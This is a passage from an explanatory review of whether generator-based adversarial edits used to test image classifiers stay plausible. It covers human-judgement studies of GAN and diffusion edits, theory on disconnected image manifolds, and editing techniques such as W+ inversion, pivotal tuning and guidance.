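They checked this on 100 randomly chosen categories for each kind of edit, comparing how much a property varies in the training photographs with how far the edit could move it. The correlation was 0.59 for brightness, 0.39 for vertical shifts, 0.37 for zoom and 0.28 for horizontal shifts. All four are positive, as the argument for plausible edits predicts, but too weak to be a rule. Variation in the photographs accounts for about 35% of the differences between categories in how far the edit could change brightness, and only about 8% for horizontal shifts, based on the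 squared correlations.

The rule isn't strict, because a generator can change a property that never varied in its training photographs. When the researchers tested StyleGAN, the predecessor of StyleGAN2, it produced green faces although its training photographs contained none. A green face has plausible parts but isn't a natural image. In a small generator of handwritten digits, large edits broke up the strokes and sometimes turned one digit into another. Adding shifted, zoomed and rotated copies to the training data made this generator more reliable.

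### Forced features in diffusion models

The door experiment doesn't seem to have a direct counterpart for diffusion models either, although researchers have forced features into them. In *One-Step is Enough*, Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) studied SDXL Turbo, which generates images from text. They trained a second network to express the model's internal values as combinations of 5,120 features per block of layers, with most features inactive at any one position. A user can paint a region of the image and add a chosen feature there while the model runs.

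In one example, Surkov and colleagues removed some of the features that made up a bunny and added features taken from a pig. The resulting animal looked partly like each. No such animal exists, so here the forced features did change what the object was. But models of this kind learn from huge collections of internet pictures, which include drawings and montages, so the hybrid may be closer to the training data than a door in the sky was to the church photographs. Surkov and colleagues measured how closely edited pictures matched the original and the new description, but did not compare edits in suitable places with edits in absurd ones.

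*DifFRACT* (2026) tested changes in position alone. The researchers found features in a text-to-image diffusion model that respond to the words "left" and "right" in the description. When they strengthened "right" and weakened "left", the red object appeared in the right half of the picture in 85% of generations, over 16 descriptions with five random starts each. When they weakened "left" by the same amount without strengthening "right", this happened in only 39%. In their example the objects were a house and a car, which can stand on either side of a picture, so the new position did not conflict with the surroundings.

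## Do people find the edited images plausible?

People can usually tell what an edited image shows, but they often notice that it isn't a photograph. The evidence below comes from studies in which researchers edited images until a classifier gave the wrong label, then showed the results to people. Most asked what the image shows, and some asked whether it looks real. None asked whether the parts were in the right places. If the smiling woman had a nose where her left eye should be, people would presumably still say she is a smiling woman, so we would learn little from their answers about how her face is arranged.

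### How Dunn's judges voted

In their 2020 experiments, Dunn and colleagues asked five people to judge each image and used the majority answer. Judges first saw the unedited BigGAN picture and chose one of four descriptions: it shows the intended class, it shows something else, it is unclear what it shows, or it shows nothing meaningful. They could open a web image search for any class they didn't know. If most judges said the picture showed the intended class, those judges then answered the same question about the edited version, shown beside the original.

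For each combination of a classifier and a group of BigGAN layers, the judges rejected about 53 of 192 unedited pictures, or 28%. Most judges did not see the intended class in these pictures, although the classifier had given every one of them that label.

In the 2021 paper by Dunn and colleagues, around 80% of the pictures that passed kept their label after the edit. The other edits, about one in five, made a recognisable picture unrecognisable or turned it into something else. The judges saw the original beside the edited version, which probably helped them, and people who saw only the edited version might have recognised fewer. The figure also depends on the size of the edits, since a tighter limit on the perturbation led to fewer changes of class.

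The 2021 paper also says the same experiments verified that BigGAN consistently generates images people would label correctly. This claim is hard to reconcile with a rejection rate of 28%.

Dunn and colleagues conceded in 2020 that even the best GANs produced pictures that were not photorealistic. They argued, as they later did with the palace example, that a picture is a fair test as long as its class is clear, which here meant that most judges agreed on it. This is a reasonable standard for finding faults. But a dog with a third eye would also meet it if most judges called it a dog, so we can't treat the 80% as the share of plausible edits.

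### Five testing tools and 220 people

Riccio and Tonella compared Dunn's method with four other testing tools. DLFuzz and DeepXplore change pixels directly, DeepJanus turns a digit into a line drawing and alters the lines, and Sinvad changes a generator's latent code. Each tool made 100 images of handwritten fives, 100 of house-number fives and 20 of pizza, the only ImageNet class in the study, except that DeepJanus made no pizza images because the researchers found no good way to draw complex objects as lines. A classifier mislabeled every image.

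The researchers recruited 220 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and showed each picture to two of them. For digits, people picked one of the ten digits or answered that the picture didn't show one. For pizzas, they could choose "pizza", the classifier's wrong label, another real-world object, or no real-world object. Each survey contained one picture with an obvious answer, and the researchers accepted a survey only if the person got that picture right. They set aside any picture whose two assessors disagreed about whether it was valid.

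In the table, the first number in each cell is the percentage of pictures that people found valid, and the second is the percentage of those that kept their label.

| Tool | What it changes | Handwritten digits | House numbers | Pizzas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DLFuzz | Pixels, slightly | 100 / 99 | 96 / 50 | 100 / 95 |
| DeepXplore | Pixels, more strongly | 81 / 92 | 77 / 79 | 90 / 94 |
| DeepJanus | Lines of a drawn digit | 100 / 93 | 61 / 9 | – |
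| Sinvad | Latent code | 100 / 58 | 90 / 9 | 60 / 83 |
| Dunn's method | Values in the generator's early layers | 99 / 54 | 81 / 46 | 100 / 100 |

### Two searches through the same generator

Dunn's method and Sinvad both used BigGAN to generate pictures of pizzas. The assessors agreed that all 20 pictures from Dunn's method were pizzas. For Sinvad, they agreed on only ten pictures and judged four of those invalid. If the two methods were equally reliable, the chance that all four invalid pictures would come from Sinvad's ten would be less than 1%.

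So the plausibility of an edit depends on the search as well as on the generator. We might have expected the opposite result, because Sinvad changes only the latent code and so stays within the images BigGAN can normally produce, while Dunn's activation perturbations may not. Riccio and Tonella think the likely reason is that Dunn's method keeps the generator's internal values within the range observed in training, while Sinvad does not. But as Dunn and colleagues describe it, their method doesn't strictly enforce such a range either. It makes extreme values less likely by scaling each change to the value's usual spread and starting with small changes.

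The perfect score for Dunn's method is weak evidence about eyes and noses. Even if an edit failed 14% of the time, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no failures in 20 pictures. Pizza is also an easy class because its parts have no fixed arrangement, so an edit that moves the olives can't put them in the wrong place.

The arrangement of strokes does matter for digits, and Dunn's method preserved far fewer labels there. People found 99% of its handwritten digits valid, but only 54% of the valid ones were still fives. These edits mostly fit the argument for plausible edits, because they turned one plausible digit into another. They failed as tests of the classifier because its changed answer may have been correct.

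If a classifier is nearly always right about clear digits, the easiest way for an adversarial search to change its prediction may be to change the digit itself. Riccio and Tonella report that in an earlier study they found failing tests more likely to be invalid when the classifier was good than when it was poor. If that holds generally, the same search will produce a larger share of invalid images as classifiers improve.

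The low scores on house numbers need more caution, because people may have misread some pictures that still showed a five. The photographs are only 32 by 32 pixels and sometimes include neighbouring digits, and even DLFuzz, which changes pixels only slightly, kept just 50% of the labels. Dunn's method did about as well, at 46%. Sinvad kept only 9%, which is too low for misreading to be the main explanation.

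### Invalid pictures that automatic checks accepted

Riccio and Tonella also tried two programs, DAIV and SelfOracle, meant to detect invalid pictures. Each has a VAE trained on the classifier's training images and rejects a picture if the VAE reconstructs it badly. Overall, the programs' verdicts matched people's on 78% of the pictures.

That figure overstates how useful the programs were. On ImageNet, both accepted every picture, including the four from Sinvad in which people saw no real object. They still scored 87% because most of the pictures were valid. Riccio and Tonella explain that ImageNet's low-level features are so varied that a VAE trained on it can reconstruct almost any image.

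Across the three datasets, people judged 26 pictures from Sinvad and Dunn's method, the two tools that use generators, to be invalid. Both programs classified all 26 as valid. A likely reason is that the generators were trained on the same kinds of image as the VAEs, so their mistakes combine familiar parts in unfamiliar ways, as a nose in place of an eye would.

The programs rejected many pictures that people could read easily. DeepJanus drew its house numbers in black and white, while the VAEs had been trained on colour photographs. DAIV rejected all 100 of these pictures and SelfOracle rejected 99, although people judged 61% of the ones they agreed on to be valid.

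### What keeps an edit recognisable

Searching the latent code can preserve the label. Song, Shu and colleagues kept far more labels than Sinvad did (*Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, 2018). Their generator takes the intended class as an input. Their search favours codes close to a random starting point, and pictures that a second classifier still assigns to the intended class. Both preferences discourage edits that change what the picture shows.

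Five crowd workers labelled each picture and could also answer that it was not legitimate or belonged to no class. The majority gave the intended label to 85.2% of the handwritten digits, 84.2% of the house numbers and 91.1% of the faces. For Sinvad, the figures were 58% of its valid handwritten digits and 9% of its valid house numbers, and it wasn't tested on faces. The two studies also used different generators and classifiers, so we can't attribute the whole gap to the search.

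Recognition rates differed widely between classes, which the averages don't show. In a separate test with 1,000 pictures of each digit, workers recognised 96.8% of the 8s made to fool one classifier, but only 48.3% of the 1s. Their majority votes were right for 99.6% of real handwritten digits, so the low rate for 1s was not due to workers being poor at reading digits.

People find small edits even more plausible. In *Fine-grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues (2019) edited pictures from StyleGAN in two ways. Some edits changed the style values, which control features such as the camera's viewpoint, the furniture in a bedroom and the colours of materials. Others changed the random noise that StyleGAN adds at each layer to produce fine detail. The search stopped as soon as the classifier failed, usually after only two to ten steps.

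Three workers labelled each of 4,800 edited pictures, which showed cars, cats and ten kinds of scene. The majority chose the correct label for 99.7% of the noise edits and 98.7% of the style edits. *Robustness and Generalization via Generative Adversarial Training* (2021), a later version of the paper, repeats these results, so it isn't independent confirmation. The labels were also too broad to show whether every part of a picture was plausible. Some style edits added or removed whole objects, and "bedroom" would still be the correct label for a bedroom with a lamp growing out of the pillow.

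In *Assessing Neural Network Robustness via Adversarial Pivotal Tuning*, Christensen, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2022) compared methods that use the same generator, StyleGAN-XL, and found a larger gap between them than Riccio and Tonella did. Their own method, APT, finds the latent code that best reproduces a photograph and then adjusts the generator's weights until the classifier makes a mistake. The search uses the discriminator throughout to check that the picture still looks real, and stops if the picture differs too much from the photograph.

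In a study with 40 photographs, 25 people labeled the originals and the edited images. They were right about 95% of the originals and 90% of APT's edits (36 of 40), but only 12.5% of the edits (five of 40) from an older method that searches the latent code alone.

The older method may be only partly responsible for the images people failed to recognise. A latent code reproduces a photograph imperfectly, so some pictures may have been hard to recognise before the search began. When the older method instead added pixel noise to StyleGAN-XL's reconstructions, people labelled only 42.5% correctly, although small pixel changes seldom stop people from recognising an object. APT can repair a poor reconstruction because it also adjusts the generator's weights.

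People also compared APT's edits with the original photographs, and said that the class had changed in only 5% of cases. But only 32.5% of these edits fooled the classifier. People might have found more class changes if they had judged only the edits that fooled it.

Christensen and colleagues also replaced StyleGAN-XL with a diffusion model, and people labelled 85% of those edits correctly. APT's 90% is a difference of just two pictures, so it does not show that either kind of generator is better. The diffusion model dates from 2022, so this is weak evidence about current ones. People were again asked what the picture showed, and they could label an edit correctly even if a part was missing or in the wrong place.

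### Whether the edits look real

People could often tell that an edited digit was artificial, even though most of the edited digits were readable. Song and colleagues showed workers an edited digit next to a real one and asked which was synthetic. Workers picked the edited digit 76.8% of the time for edits meant to fool one classifier and 78.2% for another, where guessing would give 50%. Pixel perturbations large enough to fool the same classifiers about as often were easier to spot, and workers picked those digits 92.9% and 87.6% of the time.

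Poursaeed and colleagues asked workers whether each picture was real or generated, and included unedited StyleGAN pictures to separate the effect of the edits from flaws that were already there. Workers called 74.7% of the unedited pictures real, compared with 74.3% after noise edits and 70.8% after style edits. The edits therefore lowered that share by less than four percentage points, while workers judged about a quarter of the pictures to be generated even without edits. This supports the idea that small edits stay close to what the generator normally produces, but it doesn't show which flaws the workers noticed.

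Christensen and colleagues asked people to rate how realistic APT's edits looked on a scale from 1 to 5, and the edits scored 3.55. The researchers showed each picture on its own and reported no score for the original photographs on this question, so we can't tell how much the edits reduced realism.

Edits to real photographs can come closer to passing as real, especially if they leave the layout unchanged. In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019), Bhattad, Chong and colleagues changed only colours or textures. They showed workers an edited photograph and its original together for three seconds and asked which one was realistic. At least ten of the 598 workers judged each pair. They chose the edited version 47.6% of the time for colour and 43.3% for texture, where 50% would mean that they couldn't tell the difference.

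These scores are good, but they don't show that a generator would keep the parts of a face in a plausible arrangement. A program that recolours a photograph or changes its texture leaves the eyes and nose where they were. Dunn's method can move them, so we need separate evidence for it.

### Missing eyes and unjudged faces

Two of APT's examples show that an edited image can lose part of an object and still pass a check of the object's class. In one, the edit removes an eye from a praying mantis. Christensen and colleagues include it among the edits that preserve the class, which is correct by their definition because a mantis without an eye is still a mantis. In the other, which has a looser limit on the size of the edit, a butterfly loses its antennae. Neither edit turns one part into another.

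Faces would be the best test of whether parts stay in place, because people know well how a face should look, but the studies of edited faces are the weakest. Song and colleagues asked workers only to label each face as female or male, or to reject the picture as not legitimate. A worker who saw a misplaced nose might have rejected the picture, but could just as well have answered "female". The 91.1% of faces that got the intended label may therefore include some with misplaced parts.

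Poursaeed and colleagues edited faces too, but their crowd study covered only the scenes, cars and cats. When they tested a classifier that labels faces as male or female, they noticed that some edits removed men's beards or made women's faces more masculine. Without human labels, we don't know how often such edits changed whether people would call a face male or female.

Dunn and colleagues edited faces from a Progressive GAN, searching for changes that would make a classifier assign ten attributes at once, including "Bald", "Goatee" and "Wearing hat". Unlike in their ImageNet experiments, they set no limit on the size of the perturbation. They also lacked the resources for an independent judge, so they inspected the results themselves. They judged that most of the pictures were still recognisable as faces and had not acquired the ten attributes. The woman with a nose in place of an eye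 would pass that inspection, because the picture is still recognisable as a face and shows neither a goatee nor a hat.

The most relevant study of faces is *SemanticAdv* (Qiu, Xiao and colleagues, 2019), which tested programs that check whether two photographs show the same person. Each edit started from a change to one attribute, such as hair colour or eyeglasses. The search then blended the generator's internal values for the original face with those for the changed face, using a separate proportion for each value. Every blended value therefore lay between two values the generator had computed for real inputs, which restricts the edit much more tightly than a limit on the total size of the change.

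Qiu and colleagues collected 2,620 judgements from 77 people about which faces looked reasonable. People chose the edited faces in 39% of trials, compared with 30% for faces altered by a pixel perturbation. People did notice something wrong with the edited faces, because 39% is 11 points below the 50% expected from random guessing and the stated margin is only about two points. The researchers nevertheless describe 39% as close to 50%.

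Participants would surely have counted a nose in an eye socket as unreasonable, so this is a better test of whether parts changed than asking for a label. But they might also have rejected a face for blurry skin or an odd hair colour, and the result doesn't separate these reasons. The researchers would have had to ask people to look at each eye and nose to find out whether the parts had changed.

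## How can an edit leave the manifold when the generator is good?

A misplaced part in an edited face may come from the edit, or from a generator that produces such faces even without edits. With the GANs of ten years ago, the generator was usually the cause.

### Early GANs could not count legs

*Improved Techniques for Training GANs* (2016) describes generated animals with recognisable fur, eyes and noses that did not form a realistic anatomy. In the *NIPS 2016 Tutorial*, Ian Goodfellow showed similar failures from GANs trained on ImageNet. Some animals had the wrong number of body parts, and some objects looked too flat. One animal, which he called "Fallout Cow", had the anatomy of both a four-legged and a two-legged animal. He expected better network designs to solve many of these problems.

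GANs also miscounted in much simpler pictures. In *On the Anomalous Generalization of GANs* (2019), a GAN trained only on pictures with the same number of geometric shapes, such as two rectangles, also produced pictures with other numbers of shapes. *Evaluating the distribution learning capabilities of GANs* (2019) likewise concludes that GANs can't count, even without the noise found in natural photographs. One remedy is to give the generator the number of objects to draw, as *Multi-Class Multi-Instance Count Conditioned Adversarial Image Generation* (2021) does for several classes at once. But *Semantic Loss Functions for Neuro-Symbolic Structured Prediction* (2024) still says standard GANs struggle with structural rules, partly because they may need impossibly many examples to learn one.

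In portraits, later GANs mostly follow another structural rule, that a face has two eyes and one nose. In *Image2StyleGAN*, Abdal, Qin and Wonka (2019) credit the Progressive GAN with the first realistic faces at 1024 by 1024 pixels, and BigGAN with realistic pictures of ImageNet's many classes. But Dunn's judges rejected many of BigGAN's unedited pictures. These judgements are about whole pictures, so we can't tell from them how often a part is still missing or doubled.

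### Gaps between kinds of picture

Even a good generator may have to produce some implausible pictures. Khayatkhoei, Elgammal and Singh (2018), in *Disconnected Manifold Learning for Generative Adversarial Networks*, ask whether a picture of a bird can change gradually into a picture of a cat without showing something that is neither. If it can't, birds and cats lie on separate pieces of the natural-image manifold.

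A GAN that generates both birds and cats from a single latent code can also generate images that are neither. Suppose we move in a straight line from a code that gives a bird to a code that gives a cat. The generator is continuous, so the picture changes without jumps, and somewhere along the line it must be neither a bird nor a cat. The prior can produce codes as close as we like to any point on this line, so ordinary sampling can produce such images too. The same argument applies to the decoder of a VAE.

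Tanielian, Issenhuth and colleagues (2020) state in *Learning Disconnected Manifolds* that if the code is Gaussian and there is a limit on how fast the picture can change with the code, the support of the generator's output is connected, meaning it forms a single piece. The proof that a perfect generator never leaves the data's support assumed both continuity and an exact fit, but no generator can satisfy both if the data come in separate pieces.

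We can calculate how often a generator lands in the gap in a simple case. Suppose that each picture is a single number and that real pictures lie close to −1 or +1, so anything between −0.9 and 0.9 is implausible. The code z is one number from a standard normal distribution. Suppose also that the generator's slope is at most 10, so changing the code by 0.01 changes the picture by at most 0.1. To cross from −0.9 to 0.9 the picture has to change by 1.8, so the code has to move by at least

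1.8 / 10 = 0.18

If the generator produces both kinds of picture equally often, the narrowest possible crossing runs from −0.09 to 0.09, and the share of random draws that land in it is

P(−0.09 < z < 0.09) ≈ 7.2%

With a slope of 100, the crossing spans an interval of 0.018, and 0.7% of draws land in it. A steeper generator therefore produces fewer implausible pictures, but it would have to be discontinuous to produce none.

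The generator could also place the crossing where few random draws land. If the interval of 0.18 is centred at 2 instead of 0, only 1.0% of draws land in it. But then only 1.8% of draws produce pictures near +1, where half of the real pictures are. Khayatkhoei and colleagues describe this trade-off and suggest that it is one reason GANs leave out whole kinds of picture.

### Longer codes and more kinds of picture

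Real latent codes have a hundred or more numbers, but Tanielian and colleagues prove that the extra dimensions don't help. Their proof uses a property of Gaussian distributions. Of all the boundaries that divide the space of codes into two regions of fixed probability, a flat one has the least probability close to it. If the two regions are equally likely, the flat boundary passes through the centre and gives the same figures as the one-dimensional example.

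They measure the result as precision, which here means the share of generated pictures that fall within the support of the real ones. For two equally common clusters at a distance D, and a generator with a slope of at most L that draws from both equally often, the precision α must satisfy

α + D / (√(2π) · L) · exp(−Φ⁻¹(α/2)² / 2) ≤ 1

Φ⁻¹(α/2) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability α/2. With D = 1.8 and L = 10, the formula gives an upper limit of about 93% on the precision, which matches the 7.2% in the example.

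The limit falls as the number of clusters grows, because there are more boundaries to cross. Tanielian and colleagues also give a bound for many equally common clusters, assuming that each takes up an equal share of the codes. With the same distance and slope but 1,000 clusters, a generator that covers them all can reach a precision of at most about 83% under their bound. They expect the bound to be loose, so the best achievable precision may be lower. In their experiment with artificial data, precision came close to zero with 25 clusters that were far apart.

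These percentages don't apply to photographs, because they depend on the ratio of distance to slope, and the example assumed values for both. A generator can avoid some of the gaps. BigGAN's class label can jump from "bird" to "cat", so the generator doesn't have to produce anything in between. But Tanielian and colleagues argue that even a single class can have separate clusters, such as ImageNet's "bubble" class, because bubbles appear in many different settings.

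The researchers also looked for pictures in the gaps. A generator makes few of these because its output changes quickly as it crosses a gap, so the researchers ranked pictures by how much each one changes when its code changes slightly. The pictures that changed most included digits that looked like both a 0 and a 6, and shoes with unrealistic shapes. For handwritten digits, discarding the 20% that changed most raised the precision from 91.2% to 93.3% but lost some variety. That is a small gain for discarding a fifth of the pictures, so this measure alone is a weak test of plausibility.

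Pictures from a gap tend to blend the two sides. If portraits with and without glasses form separate clusters, a picture from the gap between them might show a face with half-formed glasses. A nose in place of an eye seems much less likely to arise this way, because neither cluster contains faces with a nose there.

### A search can find what random draws miss

Suppose that 0.1% of a generator's codes give implausible faces. If a tester makes 100 random edits, each with the same small chance of landing on one of these codes, the probability that she gets at least one implausible face is

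1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%

She will probably see none and conclude that the generator is safe. With 10,000 random edits, the probability of seeing at least one rises above 99.99%. An adversarial search can easily try that many candidates over a set of tests. But the steps of one search resemble each other, so they cover fewer different faces than the same number of independent draws.

The search also keeps only the candidates that the classifier gets wrong, and a classifier that learned from ordinary faces is probably less reliable on a face with a misplaced part. Suppose it gets 1% of plausible faces wrong and 50% of implausible ones. Then the share of its errors that involve implausible faces is

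(0.001 × 0.5) / (0.001 × 0.5 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 4.8%

This is 48 times their share among the codes. If a better classifier misclassifies 0.01% of plausible faces but still 50% of implausible ones, the share rises to 83%. These error rates are invented, but they show how improving a classifier can make the same search return mostly invalid tests. Riccio and Tonella's finding that good classifiers led to more invalid tests fits this explanation.

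If the tester limits the size of the edit, a search may also go where the generator is bad because it can achieve more there within the limit. In the steep regions between clusters, a small change to the code makes a large change to the picture, and probably to the classifier's scores. This may be how Sinvad's invalid pictures arose, but we would need to compare them with random edits of the same size to find out.

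A tight limit on the size of an edit helps keep it plausible if the classifier makes mistakes on plausible pictures close to the starting image, because the search can stop there. If the classifier makes fewer such mistakes, the search has to go further. When Dunn and colleagues allowed changes to all of BigGAN's layers, the average size of the change needed to fool the classifier was 4.2 for a standard classifier and 36 for the most accurate one they could obtain. Larger changes are more likely to produce something implausible, so this is probably a greater risk when we test better classifiers.

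### A face generator that can draw cars

Edits inside the generator can leave its normal range, and Abdal and colleagues showed how much this extends what it can draw.

Abdal and colleagues wanted to make StyleGAN reproduce a given photograph. StyleGAN first turns the code z, a list of 512 numbers, into another list w of the same length, and normally gives the same w to each of the generator's 18 layers. Using a single w gave poor results. They got much better results when they let each layer have its own list, for a total of 18 × 512 = 9,216 numbers. They call this larger space W+. The ordinary codes are the small part of W+ where all 18 lists are equal, so changing just one list in an ordinary code moves it out of that part.

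Their StyleGAN was trained only on photographs of human faces. They searched W+ for codes that would reproduce 25 pictures of faces, cats, dogs, cars and paintings, starting each search from the code of an average face. The table gives the average error of the reproductions, relative to the error for faces, and the average distance of their codes from the starting code.

| Pictures | Error relative to faces | Distance from the average face |
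|---|---|---|
| Human faces | 1.0 | 31 |
| Cats | 2.4 | 71 |
| Dogs | 3.0 | 75 |
| Cars | 4.5 | 83 |
| Paintings | 11.4 | 104 |

The cats, dogs and cars were worse than the faces but still reasonably good. So the range of a face generator, in this extended sense, can include images that have nothing to do with faces.

Abdal and colleagues also removed parts of faces from photographs before searching for the codes. When the nose was missing from the photograph, it was missing from the reproduction too, and the eyes and mouth were hardly affected. They concluded that W+ does not force a picture to be a complete face. Since W+ has codes for cars and for faces without noses, it probably also has one for the smiling woman with a nose in place of her eye.

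Although such a code exists, an edit may not reach it. Abdal and colleagues searched for those exact pictures, whereas a tester searches for a mistake by the classifier, and many mistakes may be nearby and easier to find. The tester could also limit the distance from the average face, which would exclude the cats and cars but might not exclude a face with one wrong part, because most of that face is normal.

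Plausible pictures do not always have a low error in W+ either. A portrait shifted 140 pixels to the right is still plausible, but its error was slightly higher than the average for cats.

Abdal and colleagues suspect that, even for cars, the early layers still lay out something like a face and the later layers paint over it. They suggest this because outlines of human faces appeared halfway when they blended the codes of two non-face images. If so, the layout learned from faces limits the result only while the later layers receive inputs that fit that layout.

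Changing activations allows even more freedom. The layer that Bau and colleagues edited in the church generator has far more values than the latent code. The code can therefore produce only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations of values in that layer, and almost any change to individual values gives a combination that the code can't produce.

A generator's training covers only the combinations of intermediate-layer values that latent codes produce, and an edit to those values can create other combinations. The experiment with church doors suggests that later layers often still produce a natural image from them, but training doesn't guarantee it. *Semantic Photo Manipulation with a Generative Image Prior* (Bau, Strobelt and colleagues, 2020), which describes a program that edits photos this way, nevertheless says that an edited image "will still lie on the natural image manifold",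 on the grounds that training teaches the generator to produce a natural image from any latent code.

### Changing the generator to fit a photograph

A tester who wants to edit a real photograph can also adjust the generator's weights until it reproduces that photograph. When Bau and colleagues tried this on the later layers of a Progressive GAN, the generator overfitted, becoming sensitive to small changes in its input and producing unrealistic artefacts.

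They kept the weights fixed and trained a small extra network to choose factors for each photograph, which multiplied the values in the later layers. A penalty kept these factors close to 1. The early layers stayed the same.

Roich, Mokady and colleagues (2021), in *Pivotal Tuning for Latent-based Editing of Real Images*, argue that changing the generator's weights does not spoil later edits. They first find an ordinary StyleGAN2 code, which they call the pivot, that produces a face similar to the one in the photograph. They then hold the pivot fixed and adjust the weights for 350 steps, until the pivot reproduces the photograph closely.

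They tested this on 1,000 portraits. An edit that turned the head by 15.0 degrees with ordinary codes and unchanged weights turned it by 14.9 degrees after their tuning, but by only 11.2 degrees with W+ codes. Their edited faces also looked more like the original person. After a single edit, the average similarity measured by a face-recognition network was 0.90 with their tuning, 0.82 with ordinary codes and 0.85 with W+.

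Both groups may be right about their own cases. Bau and colleagues added and removed objects in photographs of buildings and rooms, while Roich and colleagues made familiar changes to portraits, such as a different pose, age or smile. Roich and colleagues also found that tuning the weights caused artefacts in faces produced by codes far from the pivot, especially when they tuned one generator to several people.

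The tuning includes a penalty to limit the damage. At each step, the program picks a code some distance from the pivot and compares the pictures that the original and tuned generators make from it. The penalty grows with the difference between the two pictures. In a test with a generator tuned to 12 people, the penalty removed almost all the artefacts.

The penalty matters more for an adversarial search than for ordinary photo editing, because the search may leave the neighbourhood of the pivot. The scores for head angle and identity don't measure whether every part is in place. APT, which also adjusts the weights, removed an eye from a praying mantis.

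### Straight lines through a curved space

An edit can also go wrong because it moves too far in one direction. Many editing tools find a direction in StyleGAN's space of w codes, such as one that makes faces look older, and apply it to every face. *Do Not Escape From the Manifold* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2021) argues that the w codes the generator normally receives form a curved set, so a long move in a straight line leaves it.

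A small edit along a straight line may stay close to the set of normal codes while a large one ends up far outside it, just as a straight path leaves the Earth's curved surface. If you set off horizontally and kept going straight, you would be about 0.8 kilometres above the ground after 100 kilometres and about 78 kilometres above it after 1,000, so going ten times as far takes you about a hundred times as high.

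Choi and colleagues therefore choose new directions for each face. Let f be the part of the generator that turns z into w, and let J be the table of its derivatives at the face's own code, which describes how a small change in z changes w. A standard method called singular value decomposition finds directions uᵢ and vᵢ and numbers σᵢ such that

J uᵢ = σᵢ vᵢ

Moving z a short distance along uᵢ moves w along vᵢ, σᵢ times as far. Around this face, w varies most along the vᵢ with the largest σᵢ. Most of the σᵢ are close to zero, so the normal codes around a face vary mainly in a few directions.

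For longer edits, the program divides the move into short steps. After each step, it recalculates the directions and follows the one most similar to the previous one. It moves z and computes w from it, so every w on the path comes from some z.

Choi and colleagues compared their local directions with two older tools that use the same directions for every face. They generated 10,000 edited faces at each of several edit strengths and measured the FID, where lower is better. For small edits, the older tools also had a fairly low FID. For large edits, their FID rose sharply, while the FID of the local directions stayed much lower, even when the move was a straight line. Moving in short steps made the edits even more stable.

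In one example, moving a face along a general direction for "old" added only wrinkles before the image degraded. The researchers then moved in short steps, choosing the local direction closest to "old" at each one. The faces kept their quality and aged in more varied ways.

They also checked whether the space is curved by comparing the local directions at 1,000 pairs of codes. Neighbouring codes had much more similar directions than random pairs did, as we would expect in a curved space. But they only inferred that moving outside the range of normal codes caused the bad pictures. FID also can't distinguish a smeared face from a sharp one with a misplaced part, so we don't know which of these the local directions prevented.

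Long moves are risky even if we edit z itself. Suppose z consists of 100 numbers from a standard normal distribution. Its length (the ℓ2 norm) is nearly always between 8 and 12. If we start from a code of length 10 and move it by 10 in a random direction, its length becomes about 14. Fewer than one random draw in a million is that long, so the generator was almost never trained on such codes. It may therefore produce an implausible face from one, although a perfect generator would not.

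The tester can avoid this by scaling z back to a length of 10 after each step of her search. Training covers that length well, but some codes of that length may still give implausible faces, and the search could find them.

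## Do diffusion models and current image editors still produce implausible parts?

Diffusion models and current image editors still produce implausible parts, but researchers mostly report extra, missing or misshapen parts rather than one part in place of another. A diffusion model trained only on photographs of ordinary hands has generated hands with up to eight fingers. It is harder to say how often current editors damage parts they weren't asked to change, because most published figures don't measure this.

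### How a diffusion model edits a photograph

A GAN turns a code into a picture in one pass, while a diffusion model removes noise in many steps. At each step the model has a noisy picture xₜ, which mixes a clean picture x₀ with random noise ε:

xₜ = √a · x₀ + √(1 − a) · ε

The number a runs from 1, where there is no noise, down to 0, where there is nothing else. The network estimates the noise in xₜ, and removing this estimate ε̂ gives an estimate of the finished picture:

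x̂ = (xₜ − √(1 − a) · ε̂) / √a

The program then adds back slightly less noise than it removed, and repeats the step until no noise is left.

The simplest way to edit the photograph of the smiling woman is to add noise to it and then remove the noise under a new description, such as "a smiling woman with glasses". Adding more noise allows a stronger edit but preserves less of the original. If the program scales pictures so that their values vary about as much as the noise, then at a = 0.9 the noise is a third as strong as the photograph, so her face survives and the model can change only details. At a = 0.1 the noise is three times as strong as the photograph, so the model can easily add glasses but may also draw a different woman.

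The description acts through a method called guidance. The network estimates the noise twice, once with the description and once without it, and the program combines the two estimates:

ε̂ = ε̂(no text) + ω · (ε̂(text) − ε̂(no text))

The number ω is the guidance scale. At 0, the description has no effect. At 1, the program uses the estimate made with the description, and above 1 it exaggerates the difference between that estimate and the one made without the description. *CFG++* (Chung, Kim and colleagues, 2024) gives 5 to 30 as the typical range for models that generate pictures from text.

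A tester can guide a diffusion model with a classifier instead of a description. At each step, the program computes which small change to the picture would raise the classifier's score for a chosen label, and shifts the picture in that direction. The guidance scale sets how strong the shift is. If the tester uses the classifier under test and chooses a wrong label, this becomes an adversarial search.

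Another editing method, called inversion, avoids adding random noise. The program runs the denoising steps backwards from the photograph to find noise that would lead to it, then runs them forwards with a word of the description changed. Each backward step needs a noise estimate for a picture the program hasn't computed yet, so it uses the estimate for the current picture instead. Chung and colleagues show that the part of the resulting error that comes from the description grows in proportion to ω. People editing real photographs this way have to turn the guidance down, which limits how strong their edits can be.

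Many current editors take a photograph and an instruction, such as "give her glasses", and are trained on pairs of pictures from before and after an edit. They also tend to preserve less of the original photograph when they make stronger edits. *PICABench* (Pu, Zhuo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether edits obey physics, for example whether removing a lamp also removes its light. An open model called Bagel passed 45% of the checks when the instructions were short and 66% when they described the expected result. But with the detailed instructions, it also changed more of the picture outside the region it was meant to edit. The typical error there rose from about 4% to about 17% of the range of pixel values (converted from the decibels the researchers report).

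### Answers halfway between two pictures

In *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*, Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024) trained a diffusion model on simple pictures to find out why diffusion models generate impossible ones. Each training picture was black and white, 64 by 64 pixels, and divided into three columns. The first column had a 50% chance of containing a triangle, the second a square, and the third a pentagon. No training picture had two shapes of the same kind, but around 5% of the generated pictures did.

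According to the researchers, this happens because the network's output changes gradually where the correct output should change abruptly. An example with a single number shows how this works.

Suppose that every clean picture is either −1 or +1, equally often, and that the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. The network receives the noisy value x = 0.05. The odds that it came from +1 and not from −1 are

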